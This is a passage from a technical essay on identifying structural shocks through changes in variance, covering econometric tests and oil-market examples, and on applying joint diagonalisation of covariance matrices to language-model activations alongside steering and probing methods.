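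In the Great Moderation, at least, the variances of different shocks don't seem to have fallen by the same proportion. In *Testing identification via heteroskedasticity in structural vector autoregressive models*, Lütkepohl, Meitz and colleagues (2021) fitted a model of output growth and unemployment to 152 quarters of US data, with a break at the start of 1983. One shock's variance fell to 46 per cent of its earlier level and the other's to 15 per cent. Their test rejects the hypothesis that these ratios are equal, with a p-value of 0.014.

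Exactly equal ratios are probably rare. The practical problem is weak identification, which makes ordinary standard errors and confidence intervals unreliable. According to *Robust Inference in Models Identified via Heteroskedasticity* (Lewis, 2022), identification is weak when variances change very little or when several change almost in proportion.

A short calculation shows why the gap between the ratios matters so much. Suppose the variances of shocks i and j grow by factors λ_i and λ_j between two regimes, with n observations in each and bell-shaped shocks. The estimate of shock i then contains a little of shock j. Measuring both shocks in units of their standard deviation in regime 1, the typical weight on shock j is about

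√(λ_i(λ_i + λ_j)/n) / |λ_i − λ_j|

With factors of 4 and 2 and 1,000 observations per regime, the weight is 0.08. With factors of 4 and 3.8, getting the same weight takes about 130,000 observations per regime. The formula assumes that the weight is small. When the gap between the factors is small compared with the noise, the estimate is close to an arbitrary rotation of the two shocks, and standard errors based on such a formula are unreliable.

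Milunovich's simulation shows the same thing in samples of realistic size. In large samples, the method found both directions when their variances grew by factors of 3 and 1.4, but only the plane containing them when both variances tripled. With 250 observations, though, the median error in the directions was larger with the unequal factors (32 degrees) than when both variances tripled (25 degrees). The error in the plane was also larger, at 51 degrees against 21.

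The reason is that a factor of 1.4 is close to 1, the factor for the two shocks whose variances stayed constant. By the formula above, the estimate of the weaker shock would contain each constant-variance shock with a weight of about 0.41 when 250 observations are split evenly, and 0.10 when there are 4,000. So an economist with 250 observations, roughly sixty years of quarterly data, may locate the plane better with two large equal changes than with one large change and one small one. A rank test didn't help to distinguish the designs, because it rejected the hypothesis of a single independent change in 8 to 10 per cent of samples in one design and 7 to 8 per cent in the other.

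### Testing whether the ratios differ

Estimated ratios are never exactly equal, even when the true ones are, so the software returns definite directions either way. Lütkepohl and colleagues test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. Their statistic compares the geometric and arithmetic means of the estimated ratios, which are equal only when the ratios are equal. For two ratios, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom if the true ratios are equal. The second degree of freedom comes from the angle of rotation, which the data don't determine when the ratios are equal. Several earlier papers assumed only one degree of freedom for a similar test, which makes the evidence for identification look stronger than it is.

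The test often misses real differences. The table shows the share of simulated samples in which it found them. In the two-shock columns, one variance doubled and the other stayed constant. In the last column, the variances of three shocks were multiplied by 3, 2 and 1, and the entry is the share of samples in which a sequence of tests correctly concluded that all three shocks were identified.

| Observations | Two bell-shaped shocks | Two heavy-tailed shocks | All three of three shocks |
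|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 20% | 1% |
| 250 | 71% | 39% | 11% |
| 500 | 95% | 60% | 45% |

Larger models also produce the opposite error. With five variables, the test too often rejected the hypothesis of equal ratios when it was true, even with 500 observations, and Lütkepohl and colleagues found no satisfactory correction.

The world oil market is the best worked example of partial failure. Lutz Kilian had modelled oil production, world economic activity and the real oil price with three shocks: to oil supply, to demand for all industrial commodities, and to demand for oil in particular, for example because buyers fear a future shortage. Lütkepohl and colleagues fitted this model to 407 months of data with a break in October 1987. After the break, the variances of the three shocks were 2.17, 0.36 and 0.19 times their earlier values. The test does not reject that the last two ratios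 are equal (p = 0.24), although they look clearly different given their standard errors of 0.05 and 0.025.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues repeated the exercise with more lags and a slightly longer sample, and got ratios of 3.71, 0.34 and 0.16 and a p-value of 0.12. The break therefore identifies one of the three shocks, and its effects look like those of a shock to oil-specific demand. The test has low power, so the other two ratios may well differ. But when Bacchiocchi and colleagues treated them as different, the estimated response of the oil price to a supply disruption was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

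They fix the remaining angle of rotation by setting one entry of B to zero, which assumes that a supply disruption doesn't affect world economic activity within the same month. Without the information from the variances, an ordering would need three zeros. Alternatively, they assume only the signs of some responses, which gives a range of answers instead of one. Under the sign assumptions, a supply disruption raises the oil price, and the effect peaks after about six months. But they assume that the disruption raises the price for a year, so only the size and timing of the effect are findings.

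Shang and Woźniak instead test whether the variance of a particular shock changed at all. They use a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support a constant variance and a changing one. In ten monthly US series from 1974 to 2025, the evidence against a constant variance for the monetary policy shock is overwhelming in five of their six volatility models. It is weak in the sixth, where all the variances must switch at the same times and can take only two levels each.

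In simulations where two shocks had constant variance, the preferred model wrongly found a change in the first shock's variance in at most 5 per cent of samples of 260 observations, but in 19 per cent of samples of 780. When the variance did change, the model detected it in about 80 to 100 per cent of the shorter samples. In the longer samples, it detected nearly all changes when volatility varied continuously, but only about 65 to 70 per cent when volatility switched between two levels.

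A change in a shock's variance is not enough to identify it, because another shock's variance may change in proportion. Shang and Woźniak's preferred model rules this out by assuming that each variance switches independently of the others. If the shocks shared a common volatility, as Montiel Olea and colleagues describe, there would also be strong evidence of changing variances, but the shocks would still not be identified.

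### Regimes drawn in the wrong place

Rigobon argued that the regimes need not be correct, and mistakes in sorting observations into regimes do leave the directions unchanged if they are unrelated to the shocks. Lewis (2018) accepts this in *Identifying Shocks via Time-Varying Volatility* but finds that a wrong model of the variances can bias the results. The two findings are compatible because they concern different ways of defining the regimes.

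Lewis gives a two-variable case in which only one shock's variance changes. Let x₁ = s₁ + hs₂ and x₂ = gs₁ + s₂, where s₁ has constant variance. Between any two groups of dates, the variance of x₂ changes by the same amount as the variance of s₂, and the covariance of x₁ and x₂ changes by h times that amount. Dividing the change in covariance by the change in variance gives h. This works whenever the average variance of s₂ differs between the groups, even if the groups don't match true regimes or no true regimes exist.

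Now suppose that the variances never change, but someone picks out "volatile" dates by looking for large residuals. In the market where both slopes and both variances equal one and the shocks are normally distributed, this person sorts the days by whether the price change was larger or smaller than its median size. The variance of the price is then 13 times as large in the first group as in the second, while the variance of the quantity is the same. Price and quantity are uncorrelated within each group. The method therefore reports one shock that moves only the price and another that moves only the quantity, with growth factors of 13 and 1. This is the rival model that a single covariance matrix could not rule out. It is wrong, but the sorted data appear to support it decisively, and more data would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

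Real regimes fall between these extremes, and simulations by Lütkepohl and colleagues separate the two effects. They placed a break in the middle of 250 observations and ran the test with a break date fixed in advance. The test found 71 per cent of real differences when that date was correct, 56 per cent when it was set 40 per cent of the way through the sample, and 35 per cent when it was set 30 per cent of the way through. The rate of false findings stayed near the intended 5 per cent. When they estimated the date from the data instead, the rate rose to 9 per cent, and to 18 per cent with 100 observations.

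The bias was worst in one of the models that Shang and Woźniak simulated, which required each regime to contain at least three observations. When both variances were constant, the second regime usually contained about three outliers, and the model falsely detected a change in variance in all 100 samples. Their more flexible versions allow a regime to be empty, which largely removes the problem. Fixed regimes of 130 observations each, chosen without looking at the data, did not cause this problem, but with 260 observations they made the errors in the structural coefficients 26 to 73 per cent larger than those of the preferred model.

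So it matters how someone chose the regimes. A financial crisis or a change of policy is a reasonable basis for dividing the data if its date doesn't depend on the residuals. The oil market break of October 1987 meets this condition less clearly. Bacchiocchi and colleagues treat the date as given from outside, but Lütkepohl and colleagues had estimated it from nearly the same data. This probably matters little for Bacchiocchi and colleagues' conclusion, since an estimated date makes ratios look more different than they are, and the test failed to find a difference between two of them.

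Lewis proposes a method that does not require regimes. If volatility persists, a large squared residual this month predicts large squared residuals next month. In the two-variable case, dividing the covariance between x₁x₂ and last month's x₂² by the covariance between x₂² and last month's x₂² again gives h. Since the shocks are unpredictable, only the persistent part of the variance contributes to these covariances. The method requires no model of how the variances change, but the observations must be in a meaningful order and volatility must persist from one to the next.

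### When the impact matrix itself changes

Economists have good reason to doubt that B stays constant for decades, because central banks change their targets and tools. Bacchiocchi and colleagues cite several studies that find shifts in the structural coefficients as well as in the variances. With two regimes, such a shift can go unnoticed and distort every estimate, as the market example showed.

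One response is to let B change over time and use the variance changes within each period when B is constant. Camehl and Woźniak (2025) do this for US monetary policy in *Time-Varying Identification of Structural Vector Autoregressions*, using six monthly series from 1960 to 2024. Their B switches between regimes, while the variances of the shocks can change every month. The variance changes within a regime identify the monetary policy shock, so the usual zero restrictions aren't needed for identification and can be tested. The model selects the pattern of restrictions that the data support in each regime.

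It finds two regimes. In the first, which dominates before 2000, the pattern best supported by the data has the interest rate moving with inflation, output and the gap between long and short rates. In the second, which occurs mostly after 2000, especially during the global financial crisis and the pandemic, the money supply replaces that gap. If this is right, the constant B that Shang and Woźniak use for 1974 to 2025 is an approximation, and it is least reliable during the financial crisis and the pandemic, when two of their volatility peaks also occur.

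If B is allowed to change, each new B needs at least two variance regimes of its own, and a third before anything about it can be tested. Camehl and Woźniak's model partly avoids this requirement because it assumes a particular form for the volatility and keeps the effects of past values constant. Changes in B could in principle also help with identification, but Bacchiocchi and colleagues cite only three papers that use them that way.

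### Statistical assumptions in place of economic ones

Montiel Olea and colleagues object to the method itself, not only to careless use of it. An economist who identifies shocks with an ordering or an instrument needs them to be uncorrelated only over the sample as a whole. Demand and supply shocks could be positively correlated in crises and negatively correlated in calm periods, as long as the correlations cancel out. Identification through heteroskedasticity rules this out because it requires zero correlation in every regime. It therefore makes a stronger assumption than the standard methods, rather than just using information they neglect, and the standard estimates would still hold if only that stronger assumption failed.

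Montiel Olea and colleagues also doubt that a statistical assumption is a good substitute for an economic one. Someone who assumes that the Federal Reserve doesn't react to output within the month has to defend this with facts about how the Fed works, and others who know those facts can dispute it. They think this is a virtue, and point to applied microeconomics, where such defences are standard. It is much harder to say what facts about institutions would show that two shocks are uncorrelated in each of several volatility regimes.

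Their last complaint concerns sample size. If the data pooled over all regimes have a Gaussian distribution, the method has nothing to use beyond the overall covariance matrix. Economic data are rarely exactly Gaussian, but their departure from Gaussianity must also be large compared with the error in measuring it. They ask economists to at least check that the method works on simulated data that resemble their own and have the same number of observations.

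Economists who use the method had already made a case for it. Lütkepohl and colleagues think its main advantage is that its identifying conditions can be checked against the data, whereas an ordering that supplies just enough zeros fits any covariance matrix and so cannot be tested. Lewis adds that the usual economic restrictions are often controversial but changing volatility is not, since a test rejected constant variance at the 5 per cent level for 113 of 128 monthly US series. Milunovich recommends the method when no credible zero restrictions are available and sign restrictions would leave a range of answers.

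This answers part of the objection. The data can provide evidence about the variance ratios, though it is often weak, and with three or more regimes they can also provide evidence about whether one B fits them all. Lewis's count of series is weaker evidence than it looks, because one shock with a changing variance can make every series heteroskedastic. With only two regimes, no test can establish that the shocks are uncorrelated within each regime.

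The best argument from the method's users is that changes in variance can test the conventional assumptions. Kilian's oil model relies on an ordering that sets three entries of B to zero, and Lewis's method without regimes does not reject that ordering. Using the 1987 break, Lütkepohl and colleagues get a p-value of 0.109 for the three zeros, so they do not reject it either, provided that the break identifies all three shocks. If two of the variances changed by the same factor, which their test cannot rule out, only two of the zeros are testable. The same statistic then has a p-value of 0.048, which rejects the ordering at the 5 per cent level.

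## How would the method be carried out on activations, and what comes closest so far?

Researchers studying a language model can create more regimes by running chosen text through it, because the model computes an activation for every token, whereas economists can use only the regimes that have occurred. The researchers also don't need to fit a VAR.

### From tokens to directions

Joint diagonalisation works on activations much as it does on sound recordings, with groups of tokens in place of stretches of time:

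1. Choose a layer and record its activations. Every context must use the same layer, because B describes the directions at one place in the network.
2. Sort the tokens into K contexts, preferably at least three so that the model is testable, using labels from outside the network, such as the source of each document.
3. Subtract from each activation the mean of its own context.
4. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ_k in each context. This takes many more tokens than the activation has dimensions.
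5. Whiten. Average the K matrices, weighting each by its share of the tokens, to get Σ_avg. Let W be its inverse square root, the symmetric matrix for which WΣ_avgW is the identity. With the features scaled as in the lemma, Σ_avg = BB', so Q = WB is a rotation, and the whitened covariance matrices are M_k = WΣ_kW = QΛ_kQ'.
6. Diagonalise jointly. Search for the one rotation Q that brings all the matrices Q'M_kQ as close to diagonal as possible. A common algorithm rotates two coordinates at a time and repeats until no further rotation helps.
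7. Undo the whitening. The writing directions are the columns of W⁻¹Q and the reading directions are the rows of Q'W.
8. Read the variance paths off the diagonals of Q'M_kQ and report which of them are distinct. If several directions have the same path, up to sampling error, report only the space they span.

With two contexts, steps 5 to 7 give the same answer as the generalised eigenvalue problem.

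The means in step 3 matter because features are often more common in one context than another, which moves the average activation. If the average coefficients in context k differ by m_k from the point used to centre the data, the matrix for that context contains an extra term B m_k m_k' B', and m_k m_k' is not diagonal if two or more features have shifted. Suppose the cat and happy features again have variances of 1 and 1 in one context and 4 and 2 in another, and both averages are one unit higher in the second context. Centring all the data on the first context's mean then gives a "cat" coefficient that contains 0.41 units of happy for each unit of cat.

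Subtracting the means also makes the method miss features that differ between contexts only in their average. For example, a feature that is on for every French token and off for every English one has no variance in either context, so the method misses it, although comparing the two averages would reveal it.

Jointly diagonalising all the matrices in step 6 can also reduce error. In *Separation Is a Riesz Energy*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated data from eight contexts with 400 observations per dimension. When they combined the eight covariance matrices with random weights and solved a single eigenvalue problem, the error grew with the number of dimensions, while the error of joint diagonalisation stayed nearly flat. A weighted combination reduces each variance path to one number, and these numbers get closer together when there are many features.

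Bi and colleagues also describe a way to find one feature at a time, which could be useful for language models. It starts with a guess at the feature's variance path, with values g_1, …, g_K, and sums (M_k − g_kI)²/g_k² over contexts in whitened coordinates. Each feature's direction is an eigenvector of the resulting matrix, and its eigenvalue is zero only if the feature's path equals the guess. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is therefore the estimate of the feature's direction. Bi and colleagues prove that with enough data this estimate is as accurate as any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. For a feature such as "this token is a number", the guess could come from counting the number tokens in each context. The method would fail if another feature had the same path.

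### Why the variances of features should change

Suppose a feature's coefficient is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and the feature is present in a fraction p of the tokens. The coefficient and its square both have mean p, so the coefficient's variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). If a feature for sums of money is present in 1 per cent of the tokens in novels and 20 per cent of those in financial reports, its variance is about 16 times as large in the reports (0.16) as in the novels (0.0099). The largest change in the previous section's US and oil market data was roughly a factor of seven.

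If the feature's strength also varies, with mean m and variance v when it is present, its overall variance is pv + p(1 − p)m². This can change even when the firing rate p doesn't, for example if a "formal" feature is equally common in two contexts but stronger in one.

A few invented firing rates, with strength 1 throughout, show what the method would find easy and hard:

| Firing rate in context 1 | Firing rate in context 2 | Variance in context 1 | Variance in context 2 | Growth factor |
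|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.0099 | 0.16 | 16.2 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.0010 | 0.0196 | 19.6 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0% | 5% | 0 | 0.0475 | infinite |

A feature whose firing rate goes from 30 to 70 per cent has the same variance in both contexts. For rare features, p(1 − p) is close to p, so the variance path nearly follows the firing rate. Two rare features whose rates both rise twentyfold will therefore have similar variance growth factors, here 16.2 and 19.6, and separating them takes more data than separating either from a feature whose rate hasn't changed.

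The method can't distinguish between features that fire only in the same single context. For example, all features that fire only in French text have the same variance path, which is zero everywhere except in French, so by the lemma the method identifies them only as a group. Splitting the French text into novels and news would separate the features whose variances differ between the two by different factors. Contexts are therefore useful when they share many features that fire at different rates in each.

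### The block of unchanged features

Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions and 4,096 features, and only 20 of those features change variance between two contexts, each by a different factor. By the lemma, the method identifies those 20. The other 4,076 all have a generalised eigenvalue of 1, so the method cannot separate them from one another.

The features in the block can still be active and important. A feature for plural nouns, for example, may fire just as often in legal text as in news, and may strongly affect the model's output in both. Adding another context will help identify such a feature only if it changes the feature's variance.

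*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves a similar partial result for models that mix concepts nonlinearly. Comparing two classes, such as pictures of sharks and of turtles, separates the concepts found only in sharks from all the concepts that turtles have, even if other concepts don't differ enough between classes to be identified. The theorem's conditions exclude linear mixing, so it doesn't extend the lemma.

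There is a simple way to see which features have changed. In Σ_2 − Σ_1 the contributions of the unchanged features cancel, which leaves

Σ_2 − Σ_1 = Σ_j (λ_j2 − λ_j1) b_j b_j'

where the sum runs over the features that changed. In the example this matrix has rank 20, and its columns span exactly the same space as the 20 writing directions. Subtracting one covariance matrix from the other therefore finds the right space, and several existing methods for language models do something close to this. Finding the individual directions inside that space is harder.

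### Ratios and differences give different directions

The cat and happy features have writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Let their variances be (1, 1) in context 1 and (4, 2) in context 2. The covariance matrices are

Σ_1 = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] and Σ_2 = [4.72, 0.96; 0.96, 1.28]

with a semicolon between rows. As in the earlier example with these features, the generalised eigenvalue problem returns the exact reading directions, (1, −0.75) with λ = 4 and (0, 1.25) with λ = 2. Multiplying them by Σ_1 gives (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the writing directions.

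A more obvious approach is to find the ordinary eigenvectors of the difference,

Σ_2 − Σ_1 = [3.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

which are the directions along which the variance rose most and least. They are about (0.99, 0.17) and (−0.17, 0.99). The first misses the cat feature's writing direction by about 10 degrees, and the second misses the happy feature's by about 47. They are no better as reading directions, where the errors are 47 and 10 degrees. Adding the second eigenvector to an activation, in the hope of making it happier, would raise the happy coefficient by 1.23 and lower the cat coefficient by 0.91.

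As with PCA, the errors arise because the eigenvectors are at right angles but the two features' writing directions are not. If only the cat feature's variance had changed, the difference would be a multiple of b₁b₁' and its leading eigenvector would be exactly (1, 0). When more than one variance changes, the difference recovers a feature's writing direction exactly only if that direction is at right angles to those of all the other features whose variance changed.

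### Contrastive PCA

Biologists already use a weighted version of the difference. In *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the problem is that the largest variations in a dataset are often uninteresting. For one demonstration, they pasted handwritten zeros and ones onto photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA found mostly the variation in the grass, and the two digits overlapped in its plot. They then took a background set of grass photographs with no digits, and computed the leading eigenvectors of

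Σ_target − α Σ_background

With α set to 2, the zeros and ones formed separate clusters.

The number α sets how heavily the method penalises variation shared with the background. Abid and colleagues choose α with an automatic procedure that looks for values giving distinct results. They present the method as a tool for exploration and say its findings need checking by other means. De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) say in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* that few people have adopted the method because α has to be tuned.

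In the example with two features, taking context 2 as the target and context 1 as the background gives the matrix (4 − α)b₁b₁' + (2 − α)b₂b₂'. At α = 2 the happy feature cancels and the leading eigenvector is (1, 0), which is exactly the cat feature's writing direction. At α = 4 the cat feature cancels instead. These two values of α are the generalised eigenvalues. With more than two features, setting α to one feature's generalised eigenvalue cancels that feature but leaves the others mixed together. The matrix then has an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, which is the cancelled feature's reading direction. Contrastive PCA therefore contains the economists' solution, but not among the leading eigenvectors, which are the ones its users look at.

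Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, instead maximise the ratio of the target's variance to the background's, so there is no α to choose. This turns contrastive PCA into a generalised eigenvalue problem, the same calculation as Rigobon's for bonds. They use it to reduce the number of dimensions in genomics data.

### Steering with covariances

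Researchers who compare covariance matrices in language models usually do so to steer the model. *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses demonstrations of good and bad behaviour, such as truthful and made-up answers. It projects activations onto directions that covary as much as possible with the good demonstrations and as little as possible with the bad ones. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) pools the activations for both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, into one correlation matrix. It keeps the directions with large eigenvalues and shrinks the rest. A single matrix can show which space a concept occupies, but the rotation problem remains inside that space.

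Contrastive covariance steering is closer to the economists' method because it compares the covariances of many classes of text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common flaw in steering vectors. The standard vector is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that don't. If the texts that express anger are also mostly about sport, the vector will push the model towards sport as well as anger.

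Their method first averages the activations over each prompt, then takes the mean for each class of prompts and the mean of those class means. For the target class t, δ_t is the distance of its mean from this grand mean. Each class also has a scatter matrix around the grand mean,

S_c = Σ_c + δ_c δ_c'

The method then forms

A_t = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other classes)

and takes the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues. These span the k-dimensional space in which the target's activations are large compared with those of the other classes. Projecting δ_t onto that space gives the steering vector, which the method adds to the activation of every token that the model generates. The number r has the same role as α in contrastive PCA.

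Xenos and colleagues tested the idea by deliberately skewing training data towards one topic. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well a steered model works a given concept into its answers. They sorted the prompts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic. The skewed set reduced the score of the unprojected vector δ_t by 46 per cent, from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected vector kept 88 per cent of its score, reaching 0.543 without topic labels. Removing the topic direction by hand, using the labels, gave 0.583.

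As expected, projection reduced the cosine between the vector and the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071. This is good evidence that differences in scatter between classes can separate a concept from a confound in a real model. However, Xenos and colleagues tested only one kind of confound, which they had made very strong.

The main comparison covered three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and four benchmarks. TruthfulQA measures whether answers are both truthful and informative. AxBench combines ratings of concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2. The other two measure how strongly the text expresses one of the Big Five personality traits or an emotion, on a scale from 0 to 100. The results for Gemma show the pattern:

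| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Big Five | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Principal components | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Spectral editing | 79.7 | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| Contrastive covariance steering, same k and r for every concept | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
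| Contrastive covariance steering, tuned for each concept | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The tuned version outperformed all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over the next-best steering method was largest on AxBench, at 48 to 70 per cent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than the tuned version on AxBench, but not on the other benchmarks. Twenty-three people who rated 296 of the AxBench responses ranked five of the methods in the same order as the language model that did the main scoring.

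Part of that lead comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, and most of the competing methods had no comparable settings to tune. The version with k = 32 and r = 1 throughout is a fairer comparison, and it beat every competing method in 10 of the 12 cases. The projection itself also helps, since adding it to the ordinary difference of means raised the AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points, depending on the model.

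The method differs from the economists' in ways that affect identification. The eigenvectors of A_t are always at right angles, even when the features are not. With the cat and happy features, r = 1, k = 1 and equal means, the space would be the line that is 10 degrees away from the cat direction, and steering along it would add about a quarter of a unit of happy for each unit of cat. A larger k doesn't restrict the answer to one line, but the difference of means then determines the steering vector's direction within the space.

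The scatter matrices also mix changes in variance with changes in the mean, which step 3 of the procedure is meant to prevent. Mixing them is sensible for steering, because a concept present in every target prompt may show up only in the mean. But S_c is then not B times a diagonal matrix times B', even if Σ_c is, so the lemma doesn't apply.

Xenos and colleagues choose k and r by how well the steered text scores, and they don't claim to identify anything. Steering scores can't establish that a vector is the writing direction of a single feature, since a mixture of several related features might steer just as well or better. They also need examples labelled with the concept they are looking for, whereas the economists' method needs labels only for the contexts and would return directions nobody had thought to look for.

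### Pairs of opposite statements

The closest calculation to Rigobon's on a language model was developed for a different problem, finding out whether a model represents a statement as true. An existing method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", and trains a probe whose probabilities for the two statements add up to one. Its results can depend on the random starting point of training. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) replaces the training with an eigenvalue calculation that has a unique answer.

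Schouten and Bloem add the two activations in each pair. If truth is the only thing that differs between the statements, its contributions cancel in the sum, while everything the statements share doubles. A direction that represents truth should therefore have much less variance in the sums than in the original activations. They look for this direction using the difference between the covariance matrices of the sums and the original activations, and also using the ratio of the two, which means solving a generalised eigenvalue problem.

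This is a case of identification through heteroskedasticity, though Schouten and Bloem don't present it as one. Suppose feature j has variance v_j in both members of a pair, and its two coefficients have correlation ρ_j. If different features are uncorrelated, both within a statement and between the two, then

covariance of the sums = B × diag(2v_j(1 + ρ_j)) × B'

covariance of the differences = B × diag(2v_j(1 − ρ_j)) × B'

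So the sums and the differences act as two contexts with the same B. A feature that flips between the statements has ρ = −1, and one that stays the same has ρ = 1. In a perfect set of pairs, one feature flips and all the others stay the same. The method then identifies that feature and leaves the others in a single block.

Schouten and Bloem tested both versions on nine datasets, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. Where Contrast-Consistent Search gave reliable results, both versions matched its accuracy almost exactly. For example, both reached 99 per cent on statements about which country a city is in. The two versions usually scored within a point or two of each other, but on one dataset the difference version scored 82 per cent and the ratio version 73. Accuracy is a weak test of how well a method finds a direction, because a probe can classify well even when its direction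 is some distance from the true reading direction.

On COPA, a dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the probes were hardly better than chance and two eigenvalues stood out. The eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue tracked whether the answer described something pleasant, and the other predicted the correct answer 70 per cent of the time. So the pairs differed in sentiment as well as truth, and the calculation separated the two without labels for either.

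In another experiment, with four versions of each statement, Schouten and Bloem report that three orthogonal directions together encode truth and negation. They used the difference version, whose eigenvectors are orthogonal by construction, so the orthogonality is not evidence about the model.

They also wanted one direction for classifying statements (a reading direction) and another for changing what the model treats as true (a writing direction). Each of their versions returned a single vector for both purposes, and they leave the problem open. The algebra of x = Bs suggests that the ratio version returns reading directions, whether it uses the sums or the differences, and that multiplying a reading direction by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the writing direction. One could test this by checking whether the multiplied vector steers the model better than the original.

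### Autoencoders trained on differences

Another method can identify directions from pairs of texts without comparing variances. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, take two texts that differ in several unknown ways, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". They subtract one text's activation from the other's. Shared concepts, such as the round shape, cancel, leaving the writing directions of the changed concepts, each multiplied by the size of its change. The researchers train an autoencoder to rebuild these differences from as few changes as possible.

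The differences have a single covariance matrix, so the rotation problem is still there, and sparsity has to solve it. Joshi and colleagues prove that their autoencoder recovers the writing directions of the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, under these assumptions:

- The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
- The varying concepts have linearly independent directions, so there are no more of them than dimensions.
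- The changes are varied enough. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them change every other concept.
- The sizes of the changes have a continuous distribution.

The theorem requires varied changes instead of distinct variance paths. If two concepts always change together, the data can't be used to separate them, just as it can't be used to separate two features with the same variance path. Unlike the economists' method, the theorem allows the concepts to be correlated.

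The experiments used final-layer activations, mainly from the small open model Gemma-2-2B. Joshi and colleagues measured how well the learned coefficients correlate with known concepts, with 1 being perfect. On simple word pairs with two correlated concepts, their autoencoder scored 0.90 and Gemma Scope, a large set of publicly released SAEs, scored 0.58. The gap was much smaller on real text, which fits the method's assumptions less closely. The autoencoder scored 0.76 and Gemma Scope 0.74 on TruthfulQA, and they scored 0.62 and 0.61 on examples of refusal. A probe trained with labels scored 0.90 on the refusal examples.

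The theorem also requires the autoencoder to have exactly as many coefficients as there are varying concepts, and nobody knows that number for real text. With more coefficients, the match with known concepts became substantially worse, although steering became more accurate. This fits poorly with the idea that identified directions are the best ones to steer with, which Joshi and colleagues otherwise support. In their tests, a direction for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, where ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines.

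### Joint diagonalisation itself

None of these methods looks for a single set of directions, not necessarily at right angles, that diagonalizes the activation covariance matrices from several contexts at once. Three searches of arXiv found no paper that does this with a language model.

The closest work found so far is on images. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, Chen and Seghouane (2026) build joint diagonalisation into a network that has to recognise the same objects in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. They treat each style as a context and look for one set of axes that makes the covariance matrix of the network's features diagonal in every style. They want the classifier to work on a style absent from its training data, and it was competitive with existing methods on four standard benchmarks.

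This is evidence that joint diagonalisation can run on a neural network's features, but it is little evidence about the directions in an existing network. Chen and Seghouane train the network to produce features that the method can diagonalise, so a good fit is partly a result of the training. They also require the axes to be at right angles in the original coordinates, but in the procedure for activations, Q is a rotation only after whitening, and the writing directions W⁻¹Q can be at any angle.

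Other recent work on the method uses simulations and brain scans. Bi and colleagues test their theory on functional MRI data. Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, which extends joint diagonalisation to correlated components. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies independent component analysis to language model activations, but it relies on the non-Gaussian distribution of the coefficients rather than on changes in their variance.

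## Do contexts change the variances and leave the directions alone?

The method needs the same matrix B in every context. Suppose strengthening a "formal" feature moves the activation in different directions in novels and contracts. The method may then return directions that are wrong for both, and we can't detect this error from two contexts alone.

### What fixed weights guarantee

A trained network applies the same weights to every text, whereas the rules of an economy can change from one period to the next. In most language models, each neuron in an earlier layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. The directions neurons write in are therefore the same for every text, and the text determines only the coefficients.

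Concepts are less certain to keep the same direction across contexts, because a concept may involve many neurons, and which of them fire depends nonlinearly on all the preceding text. Suppose a model uses one group of neurons for bad news in film reviews and another for bad news in financial reports. "Bad news" then has two writing directions. One could also describe these as two features, each with a constant direction and zero variance in the other's context. The method can work with the second description, but B has only as many columns as the activation has dimensions, and each concept that splits this way needs an extra column.

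Covariance matrices alone can't show whether directions change. For any invertible matrix B, let S_k = B⁻¹Σ_k(B⁻¹)'. Then Σ_k = BS_kB' in every context, with the same B. Any data can therefore be described with constant directions if the coefficients may be correlated and their correlations may change. The data can test only the joint claim that the directions are constant and the coefficients are uncorrelated in every context, which means that one B makes every S_k diagonal.

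None of the studies below directly tests whether contexts change the variances but not the directions. They do show what changes between contexts, which may be the average activation, the variances, or the directions.

### Along a text and between regions

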